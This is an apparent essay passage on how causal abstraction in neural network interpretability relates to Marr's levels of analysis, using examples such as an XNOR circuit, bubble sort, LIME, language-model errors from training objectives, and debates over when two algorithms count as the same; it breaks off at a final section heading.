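Many familiar models of computation can be read as causal models. A Turing machine, for example, is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its variables are the cells of the tape, and intervening means fixing a cell's symbol so that the machine can't rewrite it. Programmers also reason causally when they debug, asking which variable caused a wrong result. Geiger and colleagues don't define *algorithm*. They accept anything that seems algorithmic, as long as one can specify its variables and what it means to intervene on them.

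A causal model specifies which values depend on which others, but not necessarily the order of the steps. For the XNOR circuit, the model doesn't specify whether the first pair is compared before or after the second. If the order matters, the model needs separate variables for separate moments. These variables can also represent loops, where a value depends on its own earlier value.

Geiger and colleagues exclude recursive functions, which mathematicians use to define what is computable. Addition, for instance, has a recursive definition in two lines:

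x + 0 = x  x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

These equations imply that 37 plus 48 is 85. A machine that counts up could follow them as instructions, and we could then intervene on its running total. But a machine that looks up the answer in a table satisfies the equations just as well. Taken only as equations, they specify which outputs go with which inputs and provide no internal variable to intervene on. The exclusion therefore seems right for Marr's purposes, since the algorithmic level is supposed to distinguish counting up from looking up.

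A more basic objection is that computational explanation is not causal. Geiger and colleagues name Gualtiero Piccinini, and Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi, as philosophers who hold this view, but adopt the causal view without arguing against them. Rusanen and Lappi argue that explanations at Marr's computational level track formal dependencies instead of causes. The cash register shows why this is plausible. The total does not depend on the order of the goods because order does not matter in addition, and no intervention on the register could change that. The objection is a good reason not to expect causal abstraction to cover the computational level. It does not apply to the algorithmic level, because whether the register carries a 1 depends on what happens inside it.

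Piccinini's objection is more basic. He argues that causal structure alone is not enough for computation, since nearly every physical system has some, and that a computing system must also be a mechanism with the function of computing. A defender could answer that training gives a network such a function, but this would add to the definition of causal abstraction, which includes only the two models and the translations between them.

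**Networks as causal models.** The claim that a trained network is a causal model is the least controversial, since every activation is computed by a known rule that a researcher can override. It is still an open question how large the model's parts should be. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives each neuron in a layer its own variable, whereas Millière and Buckner allow whole attention heads as parts. The choice can matter a good deal, because an analysis limited to attention heads will miss any operation the MLP layers carry out, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* warns.

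Geiger and colleagues also point out that their definition relates two mathematical objects. To apply it to a brain, someone must first describe the brain as a causal model, and that description could be wrong. For an artificial network, the formulas engineers used to define it already serve as a causal model.

Geiger and colleagues treat implementing an algorithm as mirroring it, an idea they take from earlier philosophers, including David Chalmers. Their definition is meant to make that idea precise. The main rival view, summed up in Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation", also requires the system's internal states to represent the same things as the algorithm's. In causal abstraction, this requirement would restrict the permitted interventions to meaningful operations on representations.

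Marr's algorithmic level covers representations as well as steps, so he cannot be neutral about what counts as a representation. For Geiger and colleagues, an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. The variable B₂ in the XNOR circuit meets all three criteria. It is 1 exactly when the objects in the second pair match, the answer depends on it, and an intervention can set it to 0 when they do match. The neurons matched with B₂ would then seem to inherit its meaning.

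Whether a wrong answer counts as misrepresentation depends on which algorithm the network is said to implement. On the input (200, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, so the correct answer is yes. The hand-built network computes 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which is positive, so it outputs no, just as it would if the second pair matched. The network could be described as implementing the XNOR circuit imperfectly and misrepresenting the small difference as a match. It could also be described as perfectly implementing a clumsier algorithm that ignores a difference when the other is more than 199 times as large. Read strictly, the definition favors the clumsier algorithm, under which nothing has been misrepresented. Geiger and colleagues conclude that talk of misrepresentation seems to depend on sometimes preferring an algorithm that describes the network less accurately, perhaps because it is simpler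 or because the larger system treats the deviations as errors to correct.

Once we have fixed the two models, the maps and the permitted translations, we can calculate whether the match holds. But if we permit every reversible translation, then under mild conditions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. This revives an old worry about theories of implementation. Geiger and colleagues still accept this definition of implementation as a minimal notion, but they hold that a true claim of implementation may not explain much.

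**From implementation to Marr's algorithmic level.** Their concession casts the most doubt on the last claim, because Marr wanted an explanation. Suppose a child solves the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she follows the XNOR algorithm. We should then expect her to solve it with arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. If she failed, we would conclude that she had learned something narrower. A match that holds only for the inputs used to find it doesn't support predictions like this about new inputs. Geiger and colleagues think predictions will be reliable only if the algorithm's variables correspond to encodings that the network itself uses on new inputs, and they expect the right restrictions to differ across tasks and kinds of system.

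Causal abstraction can also miss differences in representation that mattered to Marr. He placed the choice between numeral systems at the algorithmic level, because each system makes different information explicit. Suppose two registers both add by counting up, but one stores the running total in binary and the other in base 16. Each base-16 digit corresponds to exactly four binary digits, so we can convert the totals in either direction without loss. If the definition of causal abstraction permits this translation, each register implements the other's algorithm, and the two count as the same causal process in different notation, whereas Marr would have said that they use different representations. To preserve his distinction, a theory has to restrict the translations by some standard of what a system makes explicit, and causal abstraction doesn't provide one.

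### Rival assignments of the levels

Researchers who apply Marr's levels to neural networks disagree about what belongs at each level. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply the levels to DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, DQN's goal is to choose actions that maximize reward. At the algorithmic level, it uses Q-learning, a procedure for improving estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. The implementational level includes the neural network that stores these estimates and the method for adjusting its weights.

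The same paper then separately analyzes the visual part of such a system, a convolutional network that applies the same small pattern detectors across a whole image. This time the paper places the network at the algorithmic level and the question of how to run it efficiently on processors at the implementational level. Other writers likewise treat the trained model as the algorithm and the chips and memory as its implementation.

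*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) follows neuroscience in placing circuit studies and experiments that manipulate neurons at the implementational level. Its algorithmic level includes decoding information from neural activity and studying the geometry of neural populations. Millière and Buckner instead regard the discovery of circuits as the central work of the algorithmic level.

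| Analysis | Computational level | Algorithmic level | Implementational level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamrick and Mohamed on DQN | maximize reward | Q-learning | network architecture, training settings |
| Hamrick and Mohamed on a vision network | describe an image compactly, wherever the objects are | convolutional network | processors |
| *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* | behavior and its goals | population geometry, decoding | circuits and neurons |
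| Causal abstraction, as assembled above | input-output function | simple causal model | activations and weights |

Researchers do not always place what they call an algorithm at Marr's algorithmic level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds a common solution in networks that had seemed to work differently. It calls this solution an abstract algorithm but places it at Marr's computational level. The paper uses Marr's levels only in retrospect, to explain why earlier studies disagreed, and its main analysis does not depend on that classification.

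Some of these assignments are compatible because they describe different systems. Q-learning is how DQN learns, while a causal model of the trained network would describe how it chooses a move. Hamrick and Mohamed expected readers to disagree with their classifications and welcomed this because disagreement exposes hidden assumptions. The conflict over circuits is harder to resolve because both sides are describing the inside of a trained network.

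How causal abstraction matches Marr's levels depends largely on what counts as a medium. Marr's implementational level was about physical devices, and activations aren't physical. The same network can run on different electronics, in a laptop or a data center, and have the same activations apart from small rounding differences. By Marr's standard, the network's arithmetic is therefore already an algorithm, and causal abstraction connects it with a simpler one. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* and Hamrick and Mohamed avoid this result by allowing implementation in software. Activations would also fit into Marr and Poggio's four-level scheme, at the level of mechanisms. Hamrick and Mohamed considered dividing the algorithmic level in two for similar reasons.

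Ku and colleagues report that the cognitive scientists Allen Newell and John Anderson also wanted to separate algorithms from the cognitive architecture that runs them. Ku and colleagues add that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementational levels, so some explanations will span both.

### A chain of descriptions

Causal abstraction cannot settle where the line should go, because it allows any number of levels. Suppose M₂ is an exact transformation of M₁ under the maps τ₁ and ω₁, and M₃ is an exact transformation of M₂ under τ₂ and ω₂. Then, for every intervention i that the combined maps cover,

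τ₂(τ₁(Run(M₁ with i))) = τ₂(Run(M₂ with ω₁(i))) = Run(M₃ with ω₂(ω₁(i)))

Since M₂ is an exact transformation of M₁, and M₃ is an exact transformation of M₂, M₃ is also an exact transformation of M₁, as Rubenstein and colleagues proved in 2017. *Causal Abstraction* mentions assembly code, which consists of basic machine instructions, and the hardware that runs it by operating on bits of memory. If the hand-built network runs on a laptop, we can continue upward from those instructions to the thirteen neurons and then to the XNOR circuit.

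The paper works through a longer chain for bubble sort, a simple method of putting a list in order. The computer passes along the list, compares each item with the next, and swaps them if the larger comes first. It repeats these passes until no swaps are needed. On the list 3, 2, 1, the first pass gives 2, 1, 3 and the second gives 1, 2, 3. *Causal Abstraction* describes this process with four causal models:

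- The most detailed has a variable for every comparison, for every item as it moves along the list, and for every position after each pass.
- Marginalization removes the comparisons and the moving items. What remains is the sequence of lists 3, 2, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3, with each list determined by the one before.
- Variable merge combines all the later values of each position into one variable. The first position now has the history 2, 1, 1 and so on, and the second has 1, 2, 2 and so on.
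- Value merge replaces each history with the value on which it settles. The resulting model takes 3, 2, 1 and gives 1, 2, 3, with nothing in between.

The last model specifies only the function, so any correct sorting method would fit it. The first two both look like descriptions of an algorithm, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one is the algorithmic level. A programmer might want either, depending on whether the details of a single pass matter.

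The descriptions need not form a single sequence from less to more abstract. We can drop either B₁ or B₂ from the XNOR circuit and keep the other, and both results are constructive abstractions of the circuit. But as long as the inputs keep their places, neither result is a constructive abstraction of the other, because one retains only the comparison of the first pair (B₁) and the other only the comparison of the second (B₂).

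Chandaria and colleagues also concede that coarse-graining does not forbid "ten levels, or a hundred". They divide Marr's implementational level into three, which gives five levels in total. They count a level as justified only if some serious theory needs it and the next coarser level cannot express what that theory refers to. They argue that Marr's three levels likewise came from the descriptions his explanatory project required. On this view, a researcher who wants to know why a network gives a particular wrong answer may need a finer algorithmic description than one who wants to know whether it will handle arrows, and both descriptions can be faithful abstractions of the same activations.

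## Where input-output descriptions belong

The behavior of a system is the function from its inputs to its outputs. *Causal Abstraction* represents this function as a causal model with two variables, in which the input X causes the output Y by the rule Y = f(X). For the hierarchical equality task, X has sixteen possible values, one for each list of four zeros and ones, and Y is yes or no.

To compare this two-variable model with a network, we group all the input neurons into X and all the output neurons into Y and leave out everything else. The model is a constructive abstraction of the network exactly when the network outputs f(x) for every input x. Supplying an input is an intervention, so ordinary behavioral testing is a causal test, though it is the least demanding one in the theory. Researchers disagree about whether passing it is enough for Marr's computational level.

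### Removing the steps from bubble sort

The bubble sort models show what we lose when we reduce a model to two variables. On the list 4, 2, 3, 1, the first pass moves the 4 to the end, which gives 2, 3, 1, 4. The second pass gives 2, 1, 3, 4, the third gives 1, 2, 3, 4, and a fourth changes nothing.

In the most detailed model, we can override a single comparison. Suppose we make the computer treat 3 as larger than 4 in the first pass. It leaves the 4 in second place and carries the 3 on, so the pass ends with 2, 4, 1, 3. Later passes correct the order and the final list is still 1, 2, 3, 4, so someone who saw only the input and output would not notice the override.

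Marginalization removes the comparisons, so we can no longer run this experiment, but we can still change the list between passes. If we replace the 1 in 2, 3, 1, 4 with a 5, the final list is 2, 3, 4, 5, even though the original input contained no 5.

Variable merge then combines each position's successive values into one variable, its history. These histories depend on one another in both directions because together they must form a valid run. Value merge reduces each history to its final number, so we can no longer change the list between passes. *Causal Abstraction* stops there, with a separate variable for every position in the unsorted list and every position in the sorted one. One more variable merge joins all the starting positions into X, the unsorted list, and all the final positions into Y, the sorted list. The model then contains only these two variables, and the only experiment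 left is to supply a different list.

### What a behavioral match leaves out

When the base and the source are the same input, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reduces to ordinary accuracy, so the test cannot expose a bad match. For example, in the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, it was a mistake to match B₁ with H₁ alone. That match scores 100% on the 16 of 256 base-source combinations that use the same input twice, but only 67% on the other 240.

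Behavioral agreement can also be a matter of degree. *Causal Abstraction* gives the example of a model that adds whole numbers and a simpler one that adds only multiples of ten. To compare them, we round the inputs and the full model's output down to multiples of ten. For 37 + 48, the full model gives 85, which rounds down to 80, but the simpler one adds 30 and 40 and gives 70. They differ by 10 whenever the last digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the average difference is 4.5. This average measures how well one function approximates another, without involving any internal variable.

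LIME, a popular method for explaining the outputs of opaque models, measures its success in the same way. It takes one input x, runs the opaque model on n inputs close to x, and fits a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the answers. The measure of fit is

average distance = (1/n) × the sum, over the nearby inputs y, of the distance between N(y) and M(y)

where N is the opaque model and M the simple one. Take the input (1, 1, 1, 0), for which the hand-built network answers no, and the four inputs that differ from it in one place, for which it answers yes. The rule "no for (1, 1, 1, 0), yes for everything else" has an average distance of zero on these five inputs. It is right on only nine of all sixteen.

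Even a rule that was right on all sixteen would not show how the network works. The thirteen-neuron network and the version with two hidden neurons, which mixes the two pairs together, always have the same output, so LIME gives them the same explanation. The LIME paper presents this as an advantage because the method works on any model, whatever its internals. A decision tree does have steps of its own, but LIME never checks whether anything inside the network corresponds to them.

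### The case for identifying the two-variable model with Marr's level

Chandaria and colleagues place the input-output mapping at Marr's computational level. In their example, the computational level is sorting a list of names, the algorithmic level is bubble sort, merge sort or quick sort, and the implementation may be a program on a laptop or a person with index cards. They describe the computational level as the result of grouping all the algorithms that compute the same function. This is an attractive proposal for causal abstraction, because the same operations that lead from neurons to an algorithm would also lead from the algorithm to the computational level. But they also call this level the system's goal, as if the goal and the mapping were the same.

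The philosopher Frances Egan has defended a similar reading of Marr, which Shagrir and Bechtel describe and criticize in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*. For Egan, a computational-level theory specifies only a mathematical function. Marr's theory of early vision, for instance, gives a formula that smooths an image and takes second derivatives, which makes abrupt changes in brightness easy to find. According to Egan, the theory doesn't depend on the inputs representing light. She treats that interpretation as a gloss that connects the mathematics with the ordinary description of the system as detecting edges.

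Some debates about language models also treat similar behavior as a match at the computational level. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on what these models can teach linguists, discusses behavioral parallels between models and people in these terms. The commentators it answers doubt that such parallels reveal anything about the algorithmic or implementational level.

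### The missing "why"

Shagrir and Bechtel accept Egan's account of what a system computes but argue that it leaves out half of Marr's computational level, the explanation of why that function suits the task. Their main example is stereo vision. An object usually appears at slightly different positions in the two eyes' images, and the difference, called the disparity, indicates how far away it is. To measure disparity, the visual system must first match the points in the two images that come from the same point in the scene. With four dots in each image, there are sixteen possible pairs, of which only four are correct.

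Marr and Poggio proposed that the system pairs dots so that each has at most one partner and disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere. This describes the function but doesn't explain why it finds the correct pairs. It finds them because, in the physical world, a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and the surfaces of objects are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. Shagrir and Bechtel ask us to imagine a world of spiky objects, where disparity jumps almost everywhere. There would be no reason to expect a system that computed the same function there to find the right pairs. Its two-variable model would be the same as in our world, with the same pairings for the same images, so that model can't contain the reason the function works.

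Sometimes the function matches a relation in the world. The part of the brain that keeps the eyes steady while the head turns converts eye-velocity signals into eye-position signals. Position is the integral of velocity over time, so the circuit has to integrate. Shagrir and Bechtel do not require the function to be optimal. A rule of thumb can also have a "why" if it works because of a real connection between a cue and an outcome.

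The task also helps determine which inputs and outputs to describe. Researchers spent a century trying to explain the heat that animals generate, and stopped around 1930 when they recognized it as a waste product. The hand-built network outputs 0.01 for (1, 1, 1, 0) and 0.03 for (3, 3, 3, 0), and we count both as "no" because we know the task. The weights don't group the numbers this way, so even the two-variable model depends on some knowledge of what the network is for.

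*Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) applies Marr's full definition to language models. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, and surprisal theory uses it to predict how hard a word is for people to process. The paper argues that surprisal calculated by a language model is difficult to fit into a computational-level account, which must state the goal of the computation and why it is appropriate. It also asks researchers to understand what the model encodes between input and output. This requirement seems stricter than Marr's, since he wanted to analyze the task independently of the mechanism.

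### A network that makes errors

The two readings of the computational level differ when a network makes mistakes. Suppose we run the hand-built network on whole numbers from 0 to 200. It wrongly outputs "no" when the numbers in one pair differ by 200 and those in the other differ by 1. This happens for 1,600 of the 1.63 billion possible inputs, or about one in a million.

The function the network computes includes those 1,600 answers. A two-variable model with this function is an exact abstraction of the network, while a model with the correct function is only an approximate one. If the computational level is just behavior, the first model is the right one and the network makes no mistakes, since it always computes its own function. To call the answers mistakes, we have to compare them with the correct function, which we get from the task.

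*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) adopts the second reading. It argues that a system of symbolic rules can be the correct computational-level account of a problem that people solve, even if something like a neural network only approximates those rules. Ku and colleagues likewise start from an ideal solution and use departures from it as clues to the algorithm. For example, the probabilities of two events A and B must satisfy

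P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

When researchers asked GPT-4 for the four probabilities, the total systematically differed from zero, as it does with people's judgments. A record of inputs and outputs would contain the same answers but would not identify them as incoherent. Ku and colleagues warn that such failures may come from how a question is worded rather than a lack of the underlying ability.

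Geiger and colleagues face the same choice about a network's internal variables, because the network can misrepresent a pair only if we prefer the XNOR circuit to a more complicated algorithm that fits the network exactly. They compare this choice to the familiar question in the philosophy of science of whether an approximation can explain something better than a more accurate account.

One reason they give for sometimes preferring the simpler circuit is that a larger system may correct the network's deviations as errors. This applies to a network during training, when the loss penalizes wrong answers. It does not apply to a network whose weights are fixed or to the hand-built network, so in both cases the people who chose the task set the standard of correctness.

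Their other reason is that a simple rule can predict a network's answers to inputs researchers haven't tested, while a list of exceptions can't. This is a good reason to ignore an isolated error, but a poor one when the errors follow a pattern. For example, the clumsier algorithm, which ignores one difference when the other is more than 199 times as large, correctly predicts that the hand-built network will also fail on (400, 0, 2, 0), a failure the XNOR circuit does not predict.

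### Explaining errors from the training objective

Language models also make systematic errors. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted some of these errors from what the models are trained to do. Their method follows the psychologist John Anderson's rational analysis, which explains behavior as a good solution to a problem. Anderson defined the problem by the system's goal, its environment and its computational limits. For a language model, the goal is the training task of predicting the next word, the environment is the Internet text used for training, and the limits are those of the transformer architecture.

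A model that does this well looks for the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output)

The second factor is how common the output is in general. It shouldn't matter in a task with only one correct answer, such as decoding a cipher, because the first factor is then zero for every other answer. But a trained model is unlikely to have learned the first factor perfectly. Suppose it gives 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.01 for a wrong one that is 1,000 times as common. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 10, so the wrong sentence scores higher.

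McCoy and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks. In one, the models decoded messages in which every letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so unfamiliarity with spelling doesn't explain these results. When GPT-4 reversed the order of a list of words, it was right 97% of the time for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4 gave the correct answer, 622.4, when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion. It gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

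The analysis is presented at Marr's computational level. It gives a reason for the errors without specifying an algorithm, and it includes no claim that a model calculates the two factors separately. It covers only the first stage of training, not the later stage in which developers tune a model to follow instructions.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) studied o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second, rarer task. McCoy and colleagues conclude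 that a complete analysis of a system must consider every kind of optimization it has undergone. The results fit that conclusion, but o1 may differ from the earlier models in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new training.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) gives the learner's limits a larger role. It studies how models trained on a mixture of tasks learn a task from examples in their input. It describes training as weighing possible solutions by how well they predict and how complex they are, and the model's behavior as the weighted average of those solutions. On this account, a solution that predicts less well can still influence behavior because it is simpler.

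### Adding the environment or training to the model

Causal models can include variables outside the network, and adding them might supply the "why". For stereo vision, we could add a variable S for the surfaces in the scene, which cause the two images X, which cause the pairing Y. Another variable, R, depends on S and Y and records whether the paired points belong together. If we intervene on S to replace smooth surfaces with spiky ones, R will often change from success to failure. The larger model therefore shows that the method's success depends on smooth surfaces, which a model with only X and Y could not show.

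The causal model still doesn't explain why R matters. We could also add a variable for the heat that the processor gives off, and it would have the same status in the model as R. Someone has to choose success at pairing as the goal. Part of Marr's explanation is also geometrical rather than causal. Given how the eyes form images, smooth surfaces produce smoothly varying disparity, and no intervention on the visual system could change this.

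We could instead add the training objective and the training text to the causal model as causes of the weights, which determine the function. Geiger and colleagues leave learning out of their definition of implementation, but they think explanations must include it to predict how a system will handle new tasks or respond to further training. Embers of Autoregression implies that if we trained a language model on text in which 29 is as common as 30, its preference for answering 30 when it counts letters should shrink. McCoy and colleagues did not retrain GPT-4, so their evidence that the training text causes this preference is indirect.

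The history of a function can explain why a system computes it without showing that the function suits the system's present task. McCoy and colleagues compare language models with the human spine, which evolved from the spines of four-legged animals and is prone to pain now that people walk upright. Favoring 30 over 29 helps a language model predict text but makes it worse at counting letters. A causal model can include both the training text and the person who wants the letters counted, but whether the preference is sensible or mistaken depends on which task we judge it by.

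## When two behaviorally equivalent algorithms differ

A complete record of a system's inputs and outputs determines which function it computes, but not which algorithm it uses. If one algorithm computes a function, indefinitely many others do too, and the record fits them all equally well. More input-output tests can't distinguish them, because the record already contains every result.

Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. It seems to be repeating its input, but for 6 it outputs 126. All six answers fit the formula

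(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

and so do the next two, 727 for 7 and 2,528 for 8. More data corrected the first guess. But then the programmer explains that the last step of the program adds 2n − n, not n. No input could have revealed this. Flanagan thought that we should probably accept both programs as genuine explanations of the computer's behavior. Buller replies that they are incompatible hypotheses about what the computer does between input and output, so at most one is true. Choosing the simpler program would be a mistake here, since the computer runs the clumsier one.

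### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images in a picture-like format or as propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behavior alone could not settle the matter. An experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that use it, and a change in the processes can make up for a change in the representation.

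Anderson's proof uses three kinds of process. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus into an internal representation. Transformation, T, turns one internal representation into another, and decoding, D, turns the last one into a response. Suppose a rival theory uses different representations, and a reversible map f converts the first theory's representations into the rival's. The rival then needs only these processes:

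E* = f ∘ E  T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹  D* = D ∘ f⁻¹

We read each formula from right to left. To apply T*, we convert the rival's representation into the original one, apply T, and convert the result back. The two theories then predict the same response to every stimulus, and each step of one has a counterpart in the other.

T* can often be computed more directly than its formula suggests. Suppose one machine stores a power of two and doubles it, and another stores only the exponent, so that it has a 3 where the first has an 8. Following the formula, the second machine would turn 3 into 8, double it to 16, and turn 16 into 4, but it could get the same result by adding 1 to 3.

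Anderson worked through an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. In the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates it in small steps until the letter is upright. In Anderson's propositional version, the mind holds a list of the letter's line segments and their angles to an axis, and changes the recorded angle in equally small steps. Both theories predict longer response times for greater tilts, because a greater tilt takes more steps.

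The proof requires the rival representation to preserve every distinction that the original makes, so a theory in which the mind stored only the letter's name could not mimic either of these theories. To match the response times, each of the rival's steps must also take as long as its counterpart, which may mean assuming faster machinery. Anderson accepted that parsimony and efficiency might show how many formats people have, though not what those formats are. He thought these two criteria conflicted, since a single format would be more parsimonious but separate formats for spatial, verbal and abstract information would be more efficient. He thought only decisive physiological data could identify a format.

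In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions and that differences in representation can affect performance qualitatively. Both can be partly right, because the theorem guarantees that some set of processes will mimic the original, but not that a mind or machine with limited resources can run them. A psychologist who knew those limits could use behavior to rule out some representations.

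### Weak and strong equivalence

Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended the propositional side, distinguished weak equivalence from strong equivalence. Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974) had already used these terms in *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation*. Two procedures are weakly equivalent (here, behaviorally equivalent) if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Buller, citing Pylyshyn, says strong equivalence also requires that each intermediate state of one procedure have exactly one counterpart in the other, and that whenever the first procedure goes from one state to the next, the second goes between their counterparts. Flanagan's two programs are weakly but not strongly equivalent, because calculating 2n − n takes extra steps.

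By this definition, however, Anderson's mimic is strongly equivalent to the theory it mimics, because the map f pairs their states one to one and T* preserves every transition by construction. Anderson was happy with this consequence, since he agreed with those who felt that the distinction between two such models becomes almost meaningless. Marr could not have accepted it, since he would have distinguished two cash registers that differed only in the numerals they used.

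Strong equivalence also depends on what counts as a single step. For Pylyshyn, that depends on the functional architecture, the set of basic operations from which a system builds its algorithms. A processor with a built-in multiplication instruction can do in one step what another does through repeated addition. A researcher who claims that a step is basic also needs evidence for that claim, as LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* explains. *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) treats Pylyshyn's account of architectures as a parallel to Marr's three levels.

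### Response times and errors

Pylyshyn thought the main evidence about intermediate states was relative complexity. If an algorithm needs more steps for one problem than for another, people who use it should take longer on the first. In a 1966 experiment of this kind, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and asked whether it had been on the list. Response times rose in proportion to the length of the list but did not depend on where in the list the digit was. A search that stopped at the matching digit would have been quicker when the match came early, so the result suggests that people scan the whole list even after finding the digit. Buller cites it as a warning against assuming the brain uses the most efficient algorithm.

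We can infer an algorithm from response times only if we make assumptions about how long each step takes. Someone who compared all the digits at once, but had to divide a fixed capacity among them, would also take twice as long on a list twice as long. Anderson mentions serial versus parallel processing as another question that behavior may leave open. Buller argues that response times cannot favor one algorithm over another unless each type of computational step corresponds to a type of brain process. Otherwise the same step could involve different brain processes on different occasions, and we would have no reason to expect it to always take the same time.

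Response times are even less useful for an ordinary feedforward network, which performs the same multiplications and additions on every input. They are informative only when a model can vary how much computation it does, as o1 does when it writes more reasoning tokens on rare tasks.

Errors can sometimes distinguish two algorithms when running times do not. Suppose two programs add three numbers, a, b and c. The left-first program computes a + b and then adds c, while the right-first program computes b + c and then adds a. Each performs two additions, so their running times need not differ. But suppose each can store only the ones digit of its intermediate result. Given (5, 6, 1), the left-first program stores 1 instead of 11 and outputs 2, while the right-first program stores 7 and correctly outputs 12. Given (1, 6, 5), the right-first program fails instead.

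These errors would reveal the order of the additions to someone who knew about the storage limit. But the two faulty programs are no longer behaviorally equivalent, since they compute different functions. With enough storage, neither program would make errors. A right-first program with enough storage could also make exactly the same errors as the faulty left-first program if it had a rule that subtracts 10 from the answer whenever a + b is 10 or more.

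### What makes two algorithms different

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise definition captures what people mean when they say two programs use the same algorithm. This calls into question our assumption so far that there is a fact about whether they do. The paper was a response to the logician Richard Shore, who had asked for a definition that would allow programs in different languages to express the same algorithm but still distinguish between the algorithms of some programs that compute the same function.

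Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual version uses division. For 21 and 6, we divide 21 by 6, which leaves 3, then divide 6 by 3, which leaves 0, so the answer is 3. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, so 21 becomes 15, then 9, then 3, and then 6 becomes 3, which makes the two numbers equal. The subtraction version is slower, and a child who can't divide could still use it, yet mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm. If we program them on a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two programs become identical.

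Whether two algorithms count as the same may also depend on someone's purpose. Blass and colleagues describe two ways of using one program's output as another's input. We can store the whole output, which is fast but takes a lot of memory, or recompute each character when the second program needs it, which saves memory but takes longer. A programmer with a small device would count these as different algorithms, while one with a large computer might call the difference a detail.

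Even for one person with one purpose, small differences between algorithms can add up. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing an element called the pivot, separating the smaller elements from the larger ones, and sorting each part in the same way. A programmer might choose the first pivot by taking the median of three elements, or of five, or of seven. None of these changes seems to create a new algorithm. But if the programmer keeps adding elements until the median is taken over the whole list, choosing the pivot is practically as hard as sorting, and few people would still call the method quicksort. An equivalence relation must be transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Sameness of algorithm therefore doesn't seem to be an equivalence relation.

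This problem of grain also arises in causal abstraction, as the three descriptions of training from Geiger and colleagues illustrate. If two engineers train with Adam, one at a learning rate of 0.001 and the other at 0.01, they use the same algorithm under a description that only names Adam, but different algorithms under one that includes the learning rate. They will usually end up with different weights, so two programs can share an algorithm at some grain without being behaviorally equivalent.

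Blass and colleagues discuss a stricter definition, which requires two algorithms to have the same states, the same starting states and the same rule for moving between states. They call this "behavioral equivalence", although it requires far more than equal outputs. They find it too fine for many purposes because it treats the two versions of Euclid's method as different algorithms. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) instead counts two functional programs as the same algorithm if they have the same execution traces, or records of their steps.

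Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, defines a distance between programs instead of asking only whether they differ. We turn one program into the other through a chain of rewriting rules, each of which must preserve the function of every program to which it could apply. The distance is the complexity of the most complex rule in the chain, minimized over all possible chains. Adding a comment takes only a simple rule, but replacing one method with an unrelated one can take a very complex rule, because the rule has to contain the information that the two methods agree. Doubrovinski proves that these distances have no upper limit, and that for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no program can estimate them even roughly. The definition gives a meaning to degrees of similarity but no practical way to measure them.

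In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed a "level 1.5" between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. It specifies the information an algorithm draws on but not the steps by which it uses that information. The left-first and right-first programs both draw on facts about the sums of two numbers, so they could be the same at level 1.5. A program that looked up every triple in a stored table would differ from them, because it would draw on a separate fact for each triple. Corrupting a single fact would reveal the difference. If 2 + 3 came out as 6, the left-first program would be wrong on (2, 3, c) for every c, whereas one wrong table entry would make the lookup program wrong on only one triple.

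### A causal test on three numbers

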